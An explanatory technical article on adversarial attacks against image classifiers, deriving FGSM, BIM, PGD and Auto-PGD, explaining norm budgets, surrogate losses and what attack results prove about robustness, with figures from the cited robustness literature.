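# FGSM, BIM, PGD, Carlini-Wagner and Square: how adversarial attacks approximate the worst-case input

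## What problem are these attacks trying to solve?

An adversarial attack searches for a small change to an input that makes a trained model get that input wrong. Most of the research concerns image classifiers, although researchers had already fooled linear spam filters this way in 2004. According to the attack taxonomy from NIST (2025), the US standards agency, Christian Szegedy and Battista Biggio, working with separate groups, independently used gradient-based optimisation to find such changes in 2013. Szegedy's group called the altered inputs adversarial examples. Five of the best-known attacks since then are the Fast Gradient Sign Method (FGSM), the Basic Iterative Method (BIM), projected gradient descent (PGD), the Carlini-Wagner attack and the Square Attack. They work differently, but each tries to find, at least approximately, either the input near the original that the model handles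 worst or the smallest change that makes the model err.

Stating the problem exactly takes some notation. A classifier for $K$ classes takes an input $x$ (for an image, a long list of pixel values) and computes $K$ numbers $z_1,\dots,z_K$, the logits, one raw score per class. The class with the highest logit is the prediction. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities,

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}},$$

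and the usual training loss, cross-entropy, is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the true class $y$:

$$\mathrm{CE}(x,y) = -\log p_y = -z_y + \log \sum_j e^{z_j}.$$

For example, logits of 2, 1 and 0 give probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The loss is 0.41 if the first class is the true one and 2.41 if the third is.

### Which changes count as small

Without a limit on the change the problem is trivial, since an attacker could swap a picture of a cat for a picture of a dog. The usual limit is a norm, a measure of the size of the perturbation $\delta$, together with a budget $\epsilon$. All inputs within distance $\epsilon$ of the original form the epsilon ball. Two norms matter most here:

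$$\|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i|, \qquad \|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i \delta_i^2}.$$

The first is the largest change to any single coordinate, the second is ordinary Euclidean length.

The most common budget in the image literature is $\epsilon = 8/255$ in the $\ell_\infty$ norm. Digital images usually store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and researchers divide by 255 so that values run from 0 to 1. A budget of 8/255, about 0.031, lets the attacker move every colour value of every pixel by up to 8 levels. A value of 120 can become anything from 112 to 128, but a value of 3 can only become 0 to 11, because the result must be a valid image. *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing* (Gowal, Uesato and colleagues, 2019) gives the budget as 8/255, while *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (Uesato, O'Donoghue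 and colleagues, 2018) gives the same budget as $\epsilon = 8$.

In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) justified the L∞ norm by the limited precision of images. An 8-bit image discards any detail finer than 1/255 of the pixel range, so a classifier should not change its answer when every value changes by less than that. This argument does not cover changes as large as 8/255, which rely on the looser assumption that a change of that size is still too small to alter the true class.

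The $\ell_2$ ball has a different shape. An image from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour pictures in ten classes, has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 colour values. With an $\ell_2$ limit of 0.5, the attacker can change one value by half its range or every value by about 2 levels. The $\ell_\infty$ limit of 8 levels forbids the first of these changes but allows the attacker to change every value by 8 levels, which has an $\ell_2$ length of 1.74, so neither ball contains the other.

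Both are crude stand-ins for what people would notice or what a real attacker would do. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) called such norm limits "highly limited" as a description of real threats. They still defended the limits, arguing that they are well defined and that a model that fails within them will almost certainly fail against more realistic attackers too.

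### A maximisation inside a minimisation

With a ball in place, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put attack and defence into a single formula:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}} \Big[ \max_{\delta \in \mathcal{S}} L(\theta, x+\delta, y) \Big].$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, $\mathcal{D}$ for the distribution of labelled inputs, $\mathcal{S}$ for the set of allowed perturbations and $L$ for a loss such as cross-entropy. The inner maximisation is the attack, which holds the weights fixed and searches for the allowed perturbation with the highest loss for each input. The outer minimisation is adversarial training, which adjusts the weights to reduce the average of those worst losses. It trains the model on perturbed inputs that an attack generates against the current weights.

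Mądry and colleagues trace problems of this form to the statistician Abraham Wald. According to MacTutor's *Abraham Wald*, he defined loss functions and minimax decision rules in a 1939 paper. Wald's *Statistical Decision Functions* (1950) developed the theory of rules that minimise the maximum risk and interpreted the decision problem as a zero-sum game between two players.

The problem is hard because the attacker needs a maximum. A few hundred random samples are enough to estimate an average, but they provide very little information about the worst case. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails one time in a billion, a failure that a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of catching. An attacker therefore has to search. The loss of a deep network has many local maxima and an exact search is usually intractable, so all five attacks only approximate the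 maximum.

### Why attackers do not maximise errors directly

The attacker wants the model to give a wrong answer. The natural loss to maximize would be 0 when the model is right and 1 when it is wrong, but gradient methods cannot maximize this loss. It is constant around a correctly classified input, so its gradient there is zero, and it jumps at the decision boundary, where it has no gradient. The gradient therefore gives the attacker no information about where the boundary is, even when the input is close to it.

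So attackers climb something smoother, a surrogate loss. Gowal and colleagues name the two usual ones. The first is cross-entropy. The second is the margin,

$$m(x,y) = \max_{i \neq y} z_i - z_y,$$

the highest wrong-class logit minus the true-class logit. For logits of 2, 1 and 0 with the first class true, the margin is −1. From here on the attacker always maximises, and a positive margin means success. Papers differ on this. Uesato and colleagues subtract the other way round and minimise, and so do Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), in *Square Attack*.

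Unlike cross-entropy, the margin is positive exactly when some wrong class outscores the true one, so an adversarial example exists in the ball if and only if the largest margin in the ball is positive. Robey, Pappas and colleagues (2023) prove this equivalence in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* and give an example in which maximising cross-entropy misses an adversarial example. Here is a version with ten classes and illustrative numbers. Suppose the ball contains two candidate points. At point A the model gives the true class a probability of 0.11, one other class 0.09, and the remaining eight 0.10 each. At point B it gives the true class 0.49 and one wrong class 0.51. The model is right at A and wrong at B, but the cross-entropy is 2.21 at A and only 0.71 at B, so an attacker who maximises cross-entropy perfectly will pick A and report failure. The margin is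 −0.10 at A and +0.04 at B, so an attacker who maximises the margin will pick B.

With $K$ classes, a cross-entropy between $\log 2$ and $\log K$ is compatible with either a correct or an incorrect prediction. Above $\log K$, the true class has a probability below $1/K$, so some other class must have a higher probability. Below $\log 2$, the true class has a probability above one half, so no other class can exceed it. For ten classes, this range runs from 0.69 to 2.30, and A and B both lie inside it.

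In practice, Gowal and colleagues found that the two losses do about equally well on most models, with the margin slightly ahead in some cases. Croce and Hein (2020) found a larger gap in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*. They ran the same variant of PGD on 43 models trained to resist $\ell_\infty$ attacks, and on average it left 54.84% of test inputs correctly classified with cross-entropy and 50.42% with the margin. That four-point gap is large, since new defences often differ by less. Still, the equivalence that favours the margin concerns its true maximum, which a gradient method may never reach.

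### What a success proves, and a failure does not

When an attack succeeds, anyone can check the result: measure the distance from the original, run the model once, look at the answer. The perturbed input is a counterexample and no further argument is necessary. When an attack fails, there may be no adversarial example in the ball, or the attack may have searched badly, and the failure alone cannot separate these cases. For whatever perturbation $\hat\delta$ the attack returns,

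$$L(\theta, x+\hat\delta, y) \;\le\; \max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} L(\theta, x+\delta, y).$$

Every attack gives a lower bound on the maximal loss. The share of test inputs that the model still classifies correctly after the attack is an upper bound on robust accuracy, which is the share it classifies correctly under every allowed perturbation.

Uesato and colleagues contrast adversarial evaluation with ordinary testing. The average loss on held-out data is an unbiased estimate of the expected loss, and it can be too high or too low. An adversarial evaluation can only overestimate a model's robustness, sometimes by a large margin. In 2018 they re-examined PixelDefend, a defence with 75% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 in its original evaluation, and a stronger attack reduced that figure to below 10%.

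Each attack gives a valid upper bound on robust accuracy, so an evaluator can run several and count an input as broken if any of them breaks it. Adding an attack can lower the estimate of robust accuracy but never raise it. AutoAttack, the standard set of four attacks that Croce and Hein assembled, works on this principle. Attacks cannot give a lower bound on robust accuracy, however many are run. That requires a mathematical proof about the network, an approach that *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) described as sound but substantially harder to carry out.

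### Fixed budget or smallest change

So far the attacker has had a budget and has tried to do as much damage as possible within it. That is a fixed-budget attack:

$$\max_{\delta}\; m(x+\delta, y) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\delta\| \le \epsilon.$$

(Some authors say "maximum-confidence attack" for the same thing.) A minimum-norm attack swaps the objective and the constraint, and looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the decision:

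$$\min_{\delta}\; \|\delta\| \quad \text{subject to} \quad m(x+\delta, y) > 0.$$

In both problems, $x+\delta$ must remain a valid image. *AttackBench* (2024), a benchmark of gradient-based attacks, treats the second as more complex because the attacker has to find an adversarial example and then shrink the perturbation.

If both problems use the same norm, solving either one answers the other. If $d^*(x)$ is the smallest distance at which the model's answer changes, then, leaving aside exact ties, the ball of radius $\epsilon$ contains an adversarial example precisely when $d^*(x) \le \epsilon$. One minimum-norm run per image therefore gives robust accuracy at every budget. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) compute it as the share of inputs whose distance exceeds $\epsilon$. For five images with distances of 1, 3, 6, 9 and 14 levels out of 255, robust accuracy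 is 60% at 4/255, 40% at 8/255 and 20% at 12/255.

Estimating $d^*(x)$ with a fixed-budget attack takes repeated runs. The evaluator bisects on the budget, lowering it after a success and raising it after a failure.

Real solvers are inexact, and their error is again one-sided. A minimum-norm attack returns a distance at least as large as the true minimum, so the accuracy curve computed from these distances lies on or above the true curve. In bisection, a single failed run at a budget where an adversarial example exists wrongly sends the search to larger budgets.

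The exchange also does not work across norms. On a CIFAR-10 image, the largest single change in a perturbation of $\ell_2$ length 0.5 can be anywhere between 2 and 128 levels. An evaluator cannot tell from the smallest $\ell_2$ distance alone whether the $\ell_\infty$ ball of radius 8/255 is safe, but can always check whether the particular perturbation fits inside it.

Researchers still disagree about whether evaluators should fix a single budget. One model can be more accurate than another at 8/255 but less accurate at 12/255. Scionis and colleagues found that such reversals are common. When they varied the budget from the standard reference value, 17 CIFAR-10 defences moved by at least five places in the $\ell_2$ ranking. On ImageNet, a much larger image set with 1,000 classes, all ten models moved by at least two places under $\ell_\infty$.

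### Targets and access

An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong answer, while a targeted attack needs the model to answer with a class $t$ that the attacker chose beforehand. Someone who wants malware to pass as harmless software needs a targeted attack. Targeting each wrong class in turn can also improve an untargeted attack, because the maximum inside the margin can pull the search towards a class that never overtakes the true one. Gowal and colleagues illustrate this with a three-class linear classifier whose input is a single number. One wrong class gains on the true class to the right of the original input but never overtakes it inside the ball, while the other wrong class does overtake it to the left. An attack that climbs the margin from a random starting point goes right half the time and fails, so two runs from independent random points find a misclassification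 75% of the time. Two runs that climb $z_t - z_y$, one for each wrong class $t$, always find one.

Attacks also differ in what the attacker can observe. Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017) classified them this way in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, and NIST uses much the same division. A white-box attacker has the whole model and can compute gradients through it. A score-based attacker submits inputs, called queries, and gets back the class scores. A decision-based attacker gets back only the final label. Brendel and colleagues showed that the label alone is enough to find adversarial examples. Their method starts from a heavily altered image that the model already misclassifies, then takes random steps along the decision boundary towards the original.

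All five attacks need more than the model's final decision. FGSM, BIM and PGD are white-box, fixed-budget attacks. FGSM takes a single gradient step, BIM takes several smaller ones, and PGD also takes repeated steps, usually from a random starting point inside the ball. The Carlini-Wagner attack is the only minimum-norm method of the five, and it uses gradients to trade the size of the perturbation against a margin-like loss. The Square Attack is score-based and fixed-budget. It tries random square-shaped changes and keeps those that improve the margin, so it can still make progress on a model whose gradients are useless.

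## How do FGSM, BIM and PGD follow the gradient, in one step and in many?

FGSM, BIM and PGD raise the loss by following its gradient with respect to the input, whereas training uses the gradient with respect to the weights. Backpropagation computes either gradient by working backwards through the network's layers. Each gradient the attacker computes requires one forward and one backward pass through the model.

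### One step: FGSM

Write $g = \nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)$ for the gradient at the original input. It has one entry per colour value, and each entry is the rate at which the loss rises as that value goes up. For a small perturbation, a first-order Taylor expansion replaces the loss with a linear function:

$$L(\theta, x+\delta, y) \;\approx\; L(\theta, x, y) + \sum_i g_i\,\delta_i.$$

The first term on the right does not depend on $\delta$, so only the sum matters. Under the $\ell_\infty$ limit each $\delta_i$ can lie anywhere between $-\epsilon$ and $\epsilon$, whatever the others do, so the attacker can maximise the sum one term at a time. Where $g_i$ is positive the best choice is $+\epsilon$, and where it is negative the best choice is $-\epsilon$. Together these choices give

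$$\delta = \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(g), \qquad \text{with a predicted rise of } \epsilon \sum_i |g_i| = \epsilon\,\|g\|_1.$$

This is the Fast Gradient Sign Method, which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced in 2014. If some colour values leave the valid range, the attacker clips them. The clipped image is still the best for the linear approximation, because each value moves as far as its own limits allow.

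The $\ell_2$ limit ties the entries together, since a large change to one leaves less for the others. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, the sum cannot exceed $\|g\|_2\,\|\delta\|_2$, and it reaches that value when $\delta$ points along the gradient:

$$\delta = \epsilon\,\frac{g}{\|g\|_2}, \qquad \text{with a predicted rise of } \epsilon\,\|g\|_2.$$

For an input with two entries and the gradient $(3, -4)$, the $\ell_\infty$ step is $(\epsilon, -\epsilon)$, with a predicted rise in the loss of $7\epsilon$. The $\ell_2$ step is $(0.6\epsilon, -0.8\epsilon)$, with a predicted rise of $5\epsilon$. The $\ell_\infty$ step moves both entries by $\epsilon$, while the $\ell_2$ step moves the first entry less than the second because the loss depends on it less.

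*Improved robustness to adversarial examples using Lipschitz regularization of the loss* (2018) derives both steps from one lemma. Under a linear approximation, the loss can rise by at most $\epsilon$ times the dual norm of the gradient. The dual of the $\ell_\infty$ norm is the $\ell_1$ norm, and the $\ell_2$ norm is its own dual. The lemma also shows that each step brings the loss within order $\epsilon^2$ of its true maximum in the corresponding ball.

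For images, that guarantee is weaker than it looks because the expansion leaves out the second-order term $\tfrac12\sum_{i,j} H_{ij}\,\delta_i\delta_j$, where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives. For a CIFAR-10 image, this sum has more than nine million terms, so it can be large even though each term is tiny.

### How tiny changes add up

Goodfellow and colleagues used the same kind of addition to explain why adversarial examples exist at all. Suppose a model computes a score $w\cdot x$ from $n$ inputs, and the weights have an average magnitude of $m$. The perturbation $\epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(w)$ raises the score by

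$$\epsilon \sum_i |w_i| = \epsilon\, m\, n.$$

No single input changes by more than $\epsilon$, but the change in the score grows in proportion to the number of inputs, $n$.

With the 3,072 colour values of a CIFAR-10 image, a budget of 8/255 and weights that all have magnitude 0.05, the score rises by 4.8. If that score is the logit of a wrong class and the other logits don't change, its odds against the true class increase by a factor of more than 100. If every value instead moves up or down by 8/255 at random, most of the changes cancel and the score typically moves by about 0.09, smaller by a factor of $\sqrt{n}$, here 55. This is why a classifier can tolerate heavy random noise and still fail on a much fainter perturbation computed to fool it.

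The argument leaves out how far ahead the true class was. Whether a rise of 4.8 changes the answer depends on that lead, which may also grow with the number of inputs.

### The case where one step is exact

Logistic regression is a linear classifier for two classes. With labels $y = \pm 1$, it gives the class $+1$ the probability $\sigma(w\cdot x + b)$, where $\sigma(s) = 1/(1+e^{-s})$, and its cross-entropy loss is

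$$L = \log\!\left(1 + e^{-y(w\cdot x + b)}\right).$$

The gradient with respect to the input is $-y\,w$ times a positive number. That number varies from place to place but the signs do not, so the gradient at the original input gives the right direction for every entry throughout the ball. The loss itself is curved, but it increases steadily with the linear quantity $-y(w\cdot x+b)$, and whatever maximises this quantity also maximises the loss. FGSM therefore finds the exact maximum:

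$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L = \log\!\left(1 + e^{\,\epsilon\|w\|_1 - y(w\cdot x + b)}\right).$$

(The formula that Goodfellow and colleagues print multiplies the penalty $\epsilon\|w\|_1$ by $y$ as well, which is right only for $y = 1$.)

"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" tested FGSM on a logistic regression model that separates 3s from 7s in MNIST, a set of small greyscale images of handwritten digits. The model got 1.6% of the unaltered digits wrong, and 99% wrong at $\epsilon = 0.25$, on a scale where black and white are 0 and 1. This budget is about eight times the usual 8/255, but people can still read the altered digits because almost every MNIST pixel is close to pure black or pure white. Since FGSM is exact for this model, 99% is the highest error any attack could cause within that budget.

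This exactness is lost with a third class, even if the model is still linear. The cross-entropy gradient is then $\sum_i p_i w_i - w_y$, a mixture of the classes' weight vectors that changes with the probabilities. An attacker can still find the largest margin exactly by taking one sign step for each wrong class $t$, along $\mathrm{sign}(w_t - w_y)$, and keeping the best result.

### Are deep networks linear enough?

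A deep network has no single weight vector, and the gradient at $x$ describes it only near $x$. Goodfellow and colleagues conjectured that this matters little in practice, because designers choose components that behave almost linearly to make training easier. The most common is the ReLU, which outputs its input if positive and zero otherwise. On MNIST at $\epsilon = 0.25$, FGSM gave an error rate of 89.4% on a maxout network, in which each unit outputs the largest of several linear functions. The network's average confidence in its wrong answers was 97.6%. When Goodfellow and colleagues moved a single image of a 4 along the FGSM direction, the logits followed lines with only a few visible bends.

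Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019) tested the linearity assumption directly in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*. A ReLU network divides its input space into regions, and inside each region the logits are an exactly linear function of the input. Their algorithm, ExactLine, finds every point where a straight line passes from one region into another. They applied it to the line between an image and an FGSM version that the network misclassified. If the network were strictly linear, the whole line would lie in one region, but it crossed many. In one set of normally trained networks, the FGSM line crossed a median of 1.36 times as many regions per unit of length as a line in a random direction.

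Many regions could still have nearly the same slope, so Sotoudeh and Thakur also compared the gradient at the original image with the gradients along the way. The average error was above 250%. They concluded that their results falsified the assumption behind the linear explanation.

Their result rules out the strict version, in which an image and its adversarial counterpart share a linear region, and is a serious problem for the looser one. Its implications for FGSM as an attack are less clear. FGSM uses only the signs of the gradient and needs the loss to rise enough over the whole step, and an average error doesn't show how many signs changed. Sotoudeh and Thakur also found that the line between the two images crosses up to five times fewer regions in networks trained to resist attacks. This counts against the view that too much linearity causes adversarial examples, although a very linear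 network can still be hard to fool if its slope is gentle.

Experiments with larger budgets show more clearly where the linear approximation fails. If the loss kept rising along the FGSM direction, a larger $\epsilon$ would cause many more errors. But Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, found that the error rate on ImageNet stayed between 63% and 69% as the budget grew sixteenfold, from 2 to 32 levels out of 255. Mądry and colleagues also found successful perturbations that point against the gradient at the original image, although the linear approximation predicts that these would lower the loss. Carlini and Wagner note that FGSM was designed to be fast, not optimal.

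### BIM: smaller steps and a fresh gradient each time

The Basic Iterative Method (BIM) addresses this by taking a short step, computing the gradient again at the new point, and repeating. *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) introduced the method. For pixel values from 0 to 255, it works as follows.

1. Start at the original image, $x^0 = x$.
2. Compute the gradient of the cross-entropy loss at the current image $x^t$.
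3. Add $\alpha$ to every colour value whose gradient entry is positive and subtract $\alpha$ where it is negative.
4. Clip each value, so that it stays within $\epsilon$ of the original and within the valid range.
5. Go back to the second step until the iterations run out.

As a formula,

$$x^{t+1} = \mathrm{Clip}_{x,\epsilon}\!\left\{x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\!\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\right)\right\},$$

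where the clipping acts on each colour value separately:

$$\mathrm{Clip}_{x,\epsilon}\{x'\}_i = \min\!\big\{255,\; x_i+\epsilon,\; \max\{0,\; x_i-\epsilon,\; x'_i\}\big\}.$$

With $\epsilon = 8$, a colour value that began at 120 and has reached 130 goes back to 128.

Kurakin and colleagues set $\alpha = 1$, the smallest change an 8-bit image can record, and ran $\min(\epsilon + 4,\ 1.25\,\epsilon)$ iterations, which is 10 for $\epsilon = 8$, 20 for $\epsilon = 16$ and 36 for $\epsilon = 32$. They chose this rule heuristically, to reach the edge of the $\epsilon$-ball without too much computation. At $\epsilon = 8$, a pixel value whose gradient never changes sign reaches the edge in eight steps, so the two extra steps leave room for one reversal.

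The same paper describes a targeted variant, the iterative least-likely class method. It uses the same step size and number of steps, but lowers the loss for the class to which the model assigns the lowest probability on the original image. The figures below, from *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, give the share of ImageNet images that a normally trained Inception v3 network still classified correctly. The FGSM row comes from an earlier point in training than the other two, so its accuracy on unaltered images differs slightly.

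| Attack | No attack | $\epsilon=2$ | $\epsilon=4$ | $\epsilon=8$ | $\epsilon=16$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 76.8% | 40.7% | 39.0% | 37.9% | 36.7% |
| BIM | 78.3% | 31.4% | 28.1% | 26.4% | 25.9% |
| Iterative least-likely class | 78.3% | 23.3% | 5.5% | 1.8% | 0.7% |

BIM beats FGSM by roughly ten points at every budget. In a separate test on 1,000 images at $\epsilon = 16$, the error rates were 65% for FGSM, 78% for BIM and 100% for the least-likely class method. BIM also flattens out, while the least-likely class method, with the same step sizes and iteration counts, does not. The difference in these experiments must therefore come from the quantity each method optimises, not the number of steps.

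FGSM outperforms BIM when the budget is very large. In *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, BIM was the stronger attack only below about 48 levels. FGSM drove accuracy almost to zero at 128 levels, but Kurakin and colleagues point out that noise of this size also destroys the picture for people.

FGSM's one advantage is that its images fool other models more often. Of the FGSM images that fooled one Inception v3 network at $\epsilon = 16$, 56% also fooled a second one that had started training from different random weights. The share was 46% for BIM and 13% for the least-likely class method. Kurakin and colleagues suggest that iterative methods fit their perturbations too closely to the weights of the network under attack.

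### PGD: projection, random starts and restarts

Mądry and colleagues recognised the same procedure as an instance of projected gradient descent, a standard method for optimisation under constraints. (The name says descent because the method goes down on minus the loss.) Each iteration takes a step without regard to the limits and then projects, which means moving a point that has left the allowed set to the nearest point inside it:

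$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\!\left(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\!\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\right)\right).$$

Nicolae, Sinn and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0*, give the two projections that matter here. In terms of the perturbation $\delta$,

$$\Pi_\infty(\delta)_i = \max\{-\epsilon,\ \min\{\epsilon,\ \delta_i\}\}, \qquad \Pi_2(\delta) = \delta\cdot\min\!\left\{1,\ \frac{\epsilon}{\|\delta\|_2}\right\}.$$

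The $\ell_\infty$ projection clips each entry of the perturbation $\delta$ to $[-\epsilon, \epsilon]$. If $\delta$ is longer than $\epsilon$, the $\ell_2$ projection shrinks it to length $\epsilon$ without changing its direction. For $\epsilon = 0.5$ and $\delta = (0.3, 0.6)$, the $\ell_\infty$ projection returns $(0.3, 0.5)$. The length of $\delta$ is about 0.67, so the $\ell_2$ projection multiplies both entries by about 0.745 and returns about $(0.22, 0.45)$.

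The image must also stay within the valid range. Under $\ell_\infty$, clipping to the ball and then to the range gives the nearest allowed image, because the allowed set is an interval for each colour value. Under $\ell_2$, shrinking and then clipping always gives an allowed image, but not necessarily the nearest one.

BIM starts from the original image and contains no randomness, so a second run only repeats the first. PGD usually starts from a random point in the ball. Each run can therefore reach a different maximum, so the attacker runs PGD several times and keeps the best result. On the robust MNIST model of Mądry and colleagues, going from one run of 40 steps to 20 runs lowered accuracy from 93.2% to 90.4%, using up to 20 times as much computation.

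For MNIST, with $\epsilon = 0.3$, Madry et al. used 40 steps of 0.01. For CIFAR-10, with a budget of 8 levels, they trained against 7 steps of 2 levels and used 20 such steps for their hardest test. The total distance matters more with a random start than with BIM's start at the original input, because a value that starts at one edge of the ball must move 16 levels to reach the other. Seven steps cover only 14 levels, while 20 steps cover 40.

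BIM clips after every step, and clipping is the $\ell_\infty$ projection, so BIM differs from PGD only in its starting point. The simplest implementation is therefore one routine for both, with the random start switched off for BIM. The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, an open-source library, implements BIM this way, as a special case of PGD.

Papers don't always use the names BIM and PGD consistently. Nicolae and colleagues give projection as the main difference between BIM and PGD, even though they have just explained that BIM projects at each step. They also say that the original BIM aimed at the least-likely class, although Kurakin and colleagues treated that as a separate method. Croce and Hein also use "PGD" for runs that start from the original image. A reader who finds "PGD" in a paper therefore has to check where the runs started and how many there were.

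### Why the sign and not the gradient itself?

The $\ell_\infty$ attacks add a multiple of the gradient's sign instead of the multiple of the gradient used in textbook projected gradient descent. As in the derivation of FGSM, they do this because the sign step raises the linear approximation most among all steps that change no entry by more than $\alpha$. *Multiple Perturbation Attack* (2022) lists the equivalent steps for several norms under the name normalised steepest ascent. PGD's step depends on the norm, and for $\ell_2$ attacks it is the gradient divided by its length.

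Mądry and colleagues give a more practical reason for using the sign, which is that it makes the step size easier to choose. The length of the gradient varies widely between images. With two classes, the cross-entropy gradient is $(1-p_y)$ times the gradient of the margin, and taking the sign removes that factor. If $p_y$, the probability the model gives the true class, is 0.5 for one image and 0.9999 for another, the factor is 5,000 times smaller for the second, so no single multiple of the raw gradient suits both.

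The sign also loses information. *Adaptive Perturbation for Adversarial Attack* (2021) accepts that the sign uses the full budget but objects that it restricts the directions in which an attack can move. In two dimensions there are only eight. *Fast Gradient Non-sign Methods* (2021) gives the angle $\varphi$ between the gradient and its sign vector:

$$\cos\varphi = \frac{\|g\|_1}{\sqrt{\|g\|_0}\;\|g\|_2},$$

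where $\|g\|_0$ is the number of entries that are not zero. For the gradient $(10, 1)$ the angle is 39 degrees. For a long gradient whose entries follow a normal distribution it is about 37 degrees, so a large angle is the ordinary case.

How much this matters depends on the number of steps. In a single step the angle is not a defect, because it measures Euclidean direction and the limit is on the largest entry. Over many small steps, an attack that follows the raw gradient would push the most influential pixels to their limits first and the rest later, and could end at a better or worse point than the sign attack. *Rethinking PGD Attack* (2023) raises the question of which works better for PGD. It cites earlier experiments in which the sign clearly beat the raw gradient for FGSM, and notes that the sign remains the usual choice for $\ell_\infty$ attacks despite the lost information.

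### What a fixed step size gets wrong

Using the sign causes another difficulty when there are many steps. A raw gradient shrinks as the attack approaches a smooth maximum, so the steps shrink with it, but sign steps stay the same size however small the gradient gets. Suppose the loss depends on a single colour value and peaks at a change of 3 levels, and PGD starts at 0 with steps of 2. It goes to 2, then to 4, where the gradient points back, and keeps alternating between 2 and 4. Steps of 1 would land on the peak, but they would take longer to cross a large ball.

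*Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (Doldo, Everett et al., 2025) found that when PGD fails on an image, it often ends up jumping between the same few points on the boundary of the ball. On one CIFAR-10 model, one run fell into a loop of two points after 845 iterations, and another fell into a loop of four after 934. PGD makes no random choices after its start, and each step depends only on the current point, so if it returns to a point it has already visited, it repeats the same steps from there.

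Croce and Hein identify three weaknesses of PGD's fixed step size. First, the result depends heavily on the size chosen, and a fixed step does not guarantee convergence even on convex problems. Second, the loss levels off after a few iterations unless the steps are extremely small, and such small steps do not give better final results. An attack run for 1,000 iterations may therefore be hardly stronger than one run for 50. Third, PGD keeps the same step size whether or not the last twenty steps raised the loss.

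### Auto-PGD: adjusting the step during the run

Auto-PGD, which Croce and Hein proposed in 2020, leaves the user only the number of iterations $N$ to choose. It begins with long steps that explore the ball and shortens them when progress stalls. Each iteration computes an ordinary PGD step and then mixes in some of the previous movement, which is called momentum. Here $s^k$ is the sign of the gradient for $\ell_\infty$ attacks and the normalised gradient for $\ell_2$ attacks, and $\eta$ is the current step size:

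$$z^{k+1} = \Pi\!\left(x^k + \eta\, s^k\right),$$

$$x^{k+1} = \Pi\!\left(x^k + 0.75\,(z^{k+1} - x^k) + 0.25\,(x^k - x^{k-1})\right).$$

The momentum damps zigzags, because movements in opposite directions partly cancel.

The first step size is $2\epsilon$, the full width of the $\ell_\infty$ ball. A sign step of that length moves every entry to its limit or past it, wherever the run began, and the projection brings any entry that overshoots back to the limit. The first move is therefore an FGSM step, except that the gradient is computed at the starting point, which may not be the original image.

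At certain checkpoints, the algorithm decides whether to halve the step. The first comes after 22% of the iterations. Each later interval is shorter than the one before by 3% of the total, but never shorter than 6%. For 100 iterations the checkpoints fall at 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. The step size halves if either of two conditions holds:

- Fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss.
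- The step size did not change at the last checkpoint, and the highest loss found so far has not improved since then.

The second condition catches loops that the first one misses. In a loop of four points, for example, the loss can rise three times and then drop back to where it was. Exactly 75% of the steps raise the loss, so the first condition never applies. But the best loss has stopped improving, so the second condition halves the step size at the next checkpoint.

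Whenever the step size halves, the attack also resumes from the point with the highest loss so far, since short steps should search near the best known candidate. In the one-dimensional example above, halving the step from 2 to 1 and resuming from either 2 or 4 takes the attack straight to the peak at 3. If every checkpoint halves the step, an attack with a budget of 8 levels starts with steps of 16 levels and finishes with steps of one sixteenth of a level.

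Croce and Hein compared Auto-PGD with six versions of PGD, with and without momentum, at step sizes of $\epsilon/10$, $\epsilon/4$ and $2\epsilon$, all with 100 iterations and five restarts. Auto-PGD beat the best of the six on 32 of 43 models trained for $\ell_\infty$ robustness when the loss was cross-entropy, and on 37 when it was the margin. The comparison is demanding because the best version can differ from model to model, and an evaluator would have to run all six to find it. Most of the models on which Auto-PGD lost had gradient masking, which makes the gradients unreliable, and the crude step of $2\epsilon$ happened to work best on them.

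With cross-entropy, Auto-PGD left an average of 54.00% of inputs correctly classified, only 0.84 points fewer than the PGD version with the best average, which used momentum and steps of $\epsilon/4$. Changing the loss from cross-entropy to the margin lowered accuracy by more than that. The main benefit of Auto-PGD is that it removes a setting that people can get wrong, particularly when they are testing their own defence and a poor choice makes it look stronger than it is.

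### Step sizes and update rules since 2025

Recent work has tried to reduce PGD's computation and improve its updates. Doldo and colleagues stop PGD when it enters a loop, which they detect by recording a short fingerprint of every perturbation it visits and checking for repeats. Their version also stops as soon as the model makes a mistake, which they report three widely used libraries did not do. The measured robust accuracy is exactly the same as for full-length PGD, because continuing around a loop would only recheck points the attack has already tried.

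The tests covered 12 robust models, with a limit of 1,000 iterations per image. Four of the five ImageNet models needed about 90% fewer iterations, and the best CIFAR model needed 96% fewer. On two CIFAR-100 models the reduction was under 2%, because loops rarely formed. When PGD succeeded, it typically took about three iterations, so nearly all the computation in an ordinary evaluation goes to images that the attack never breaks.

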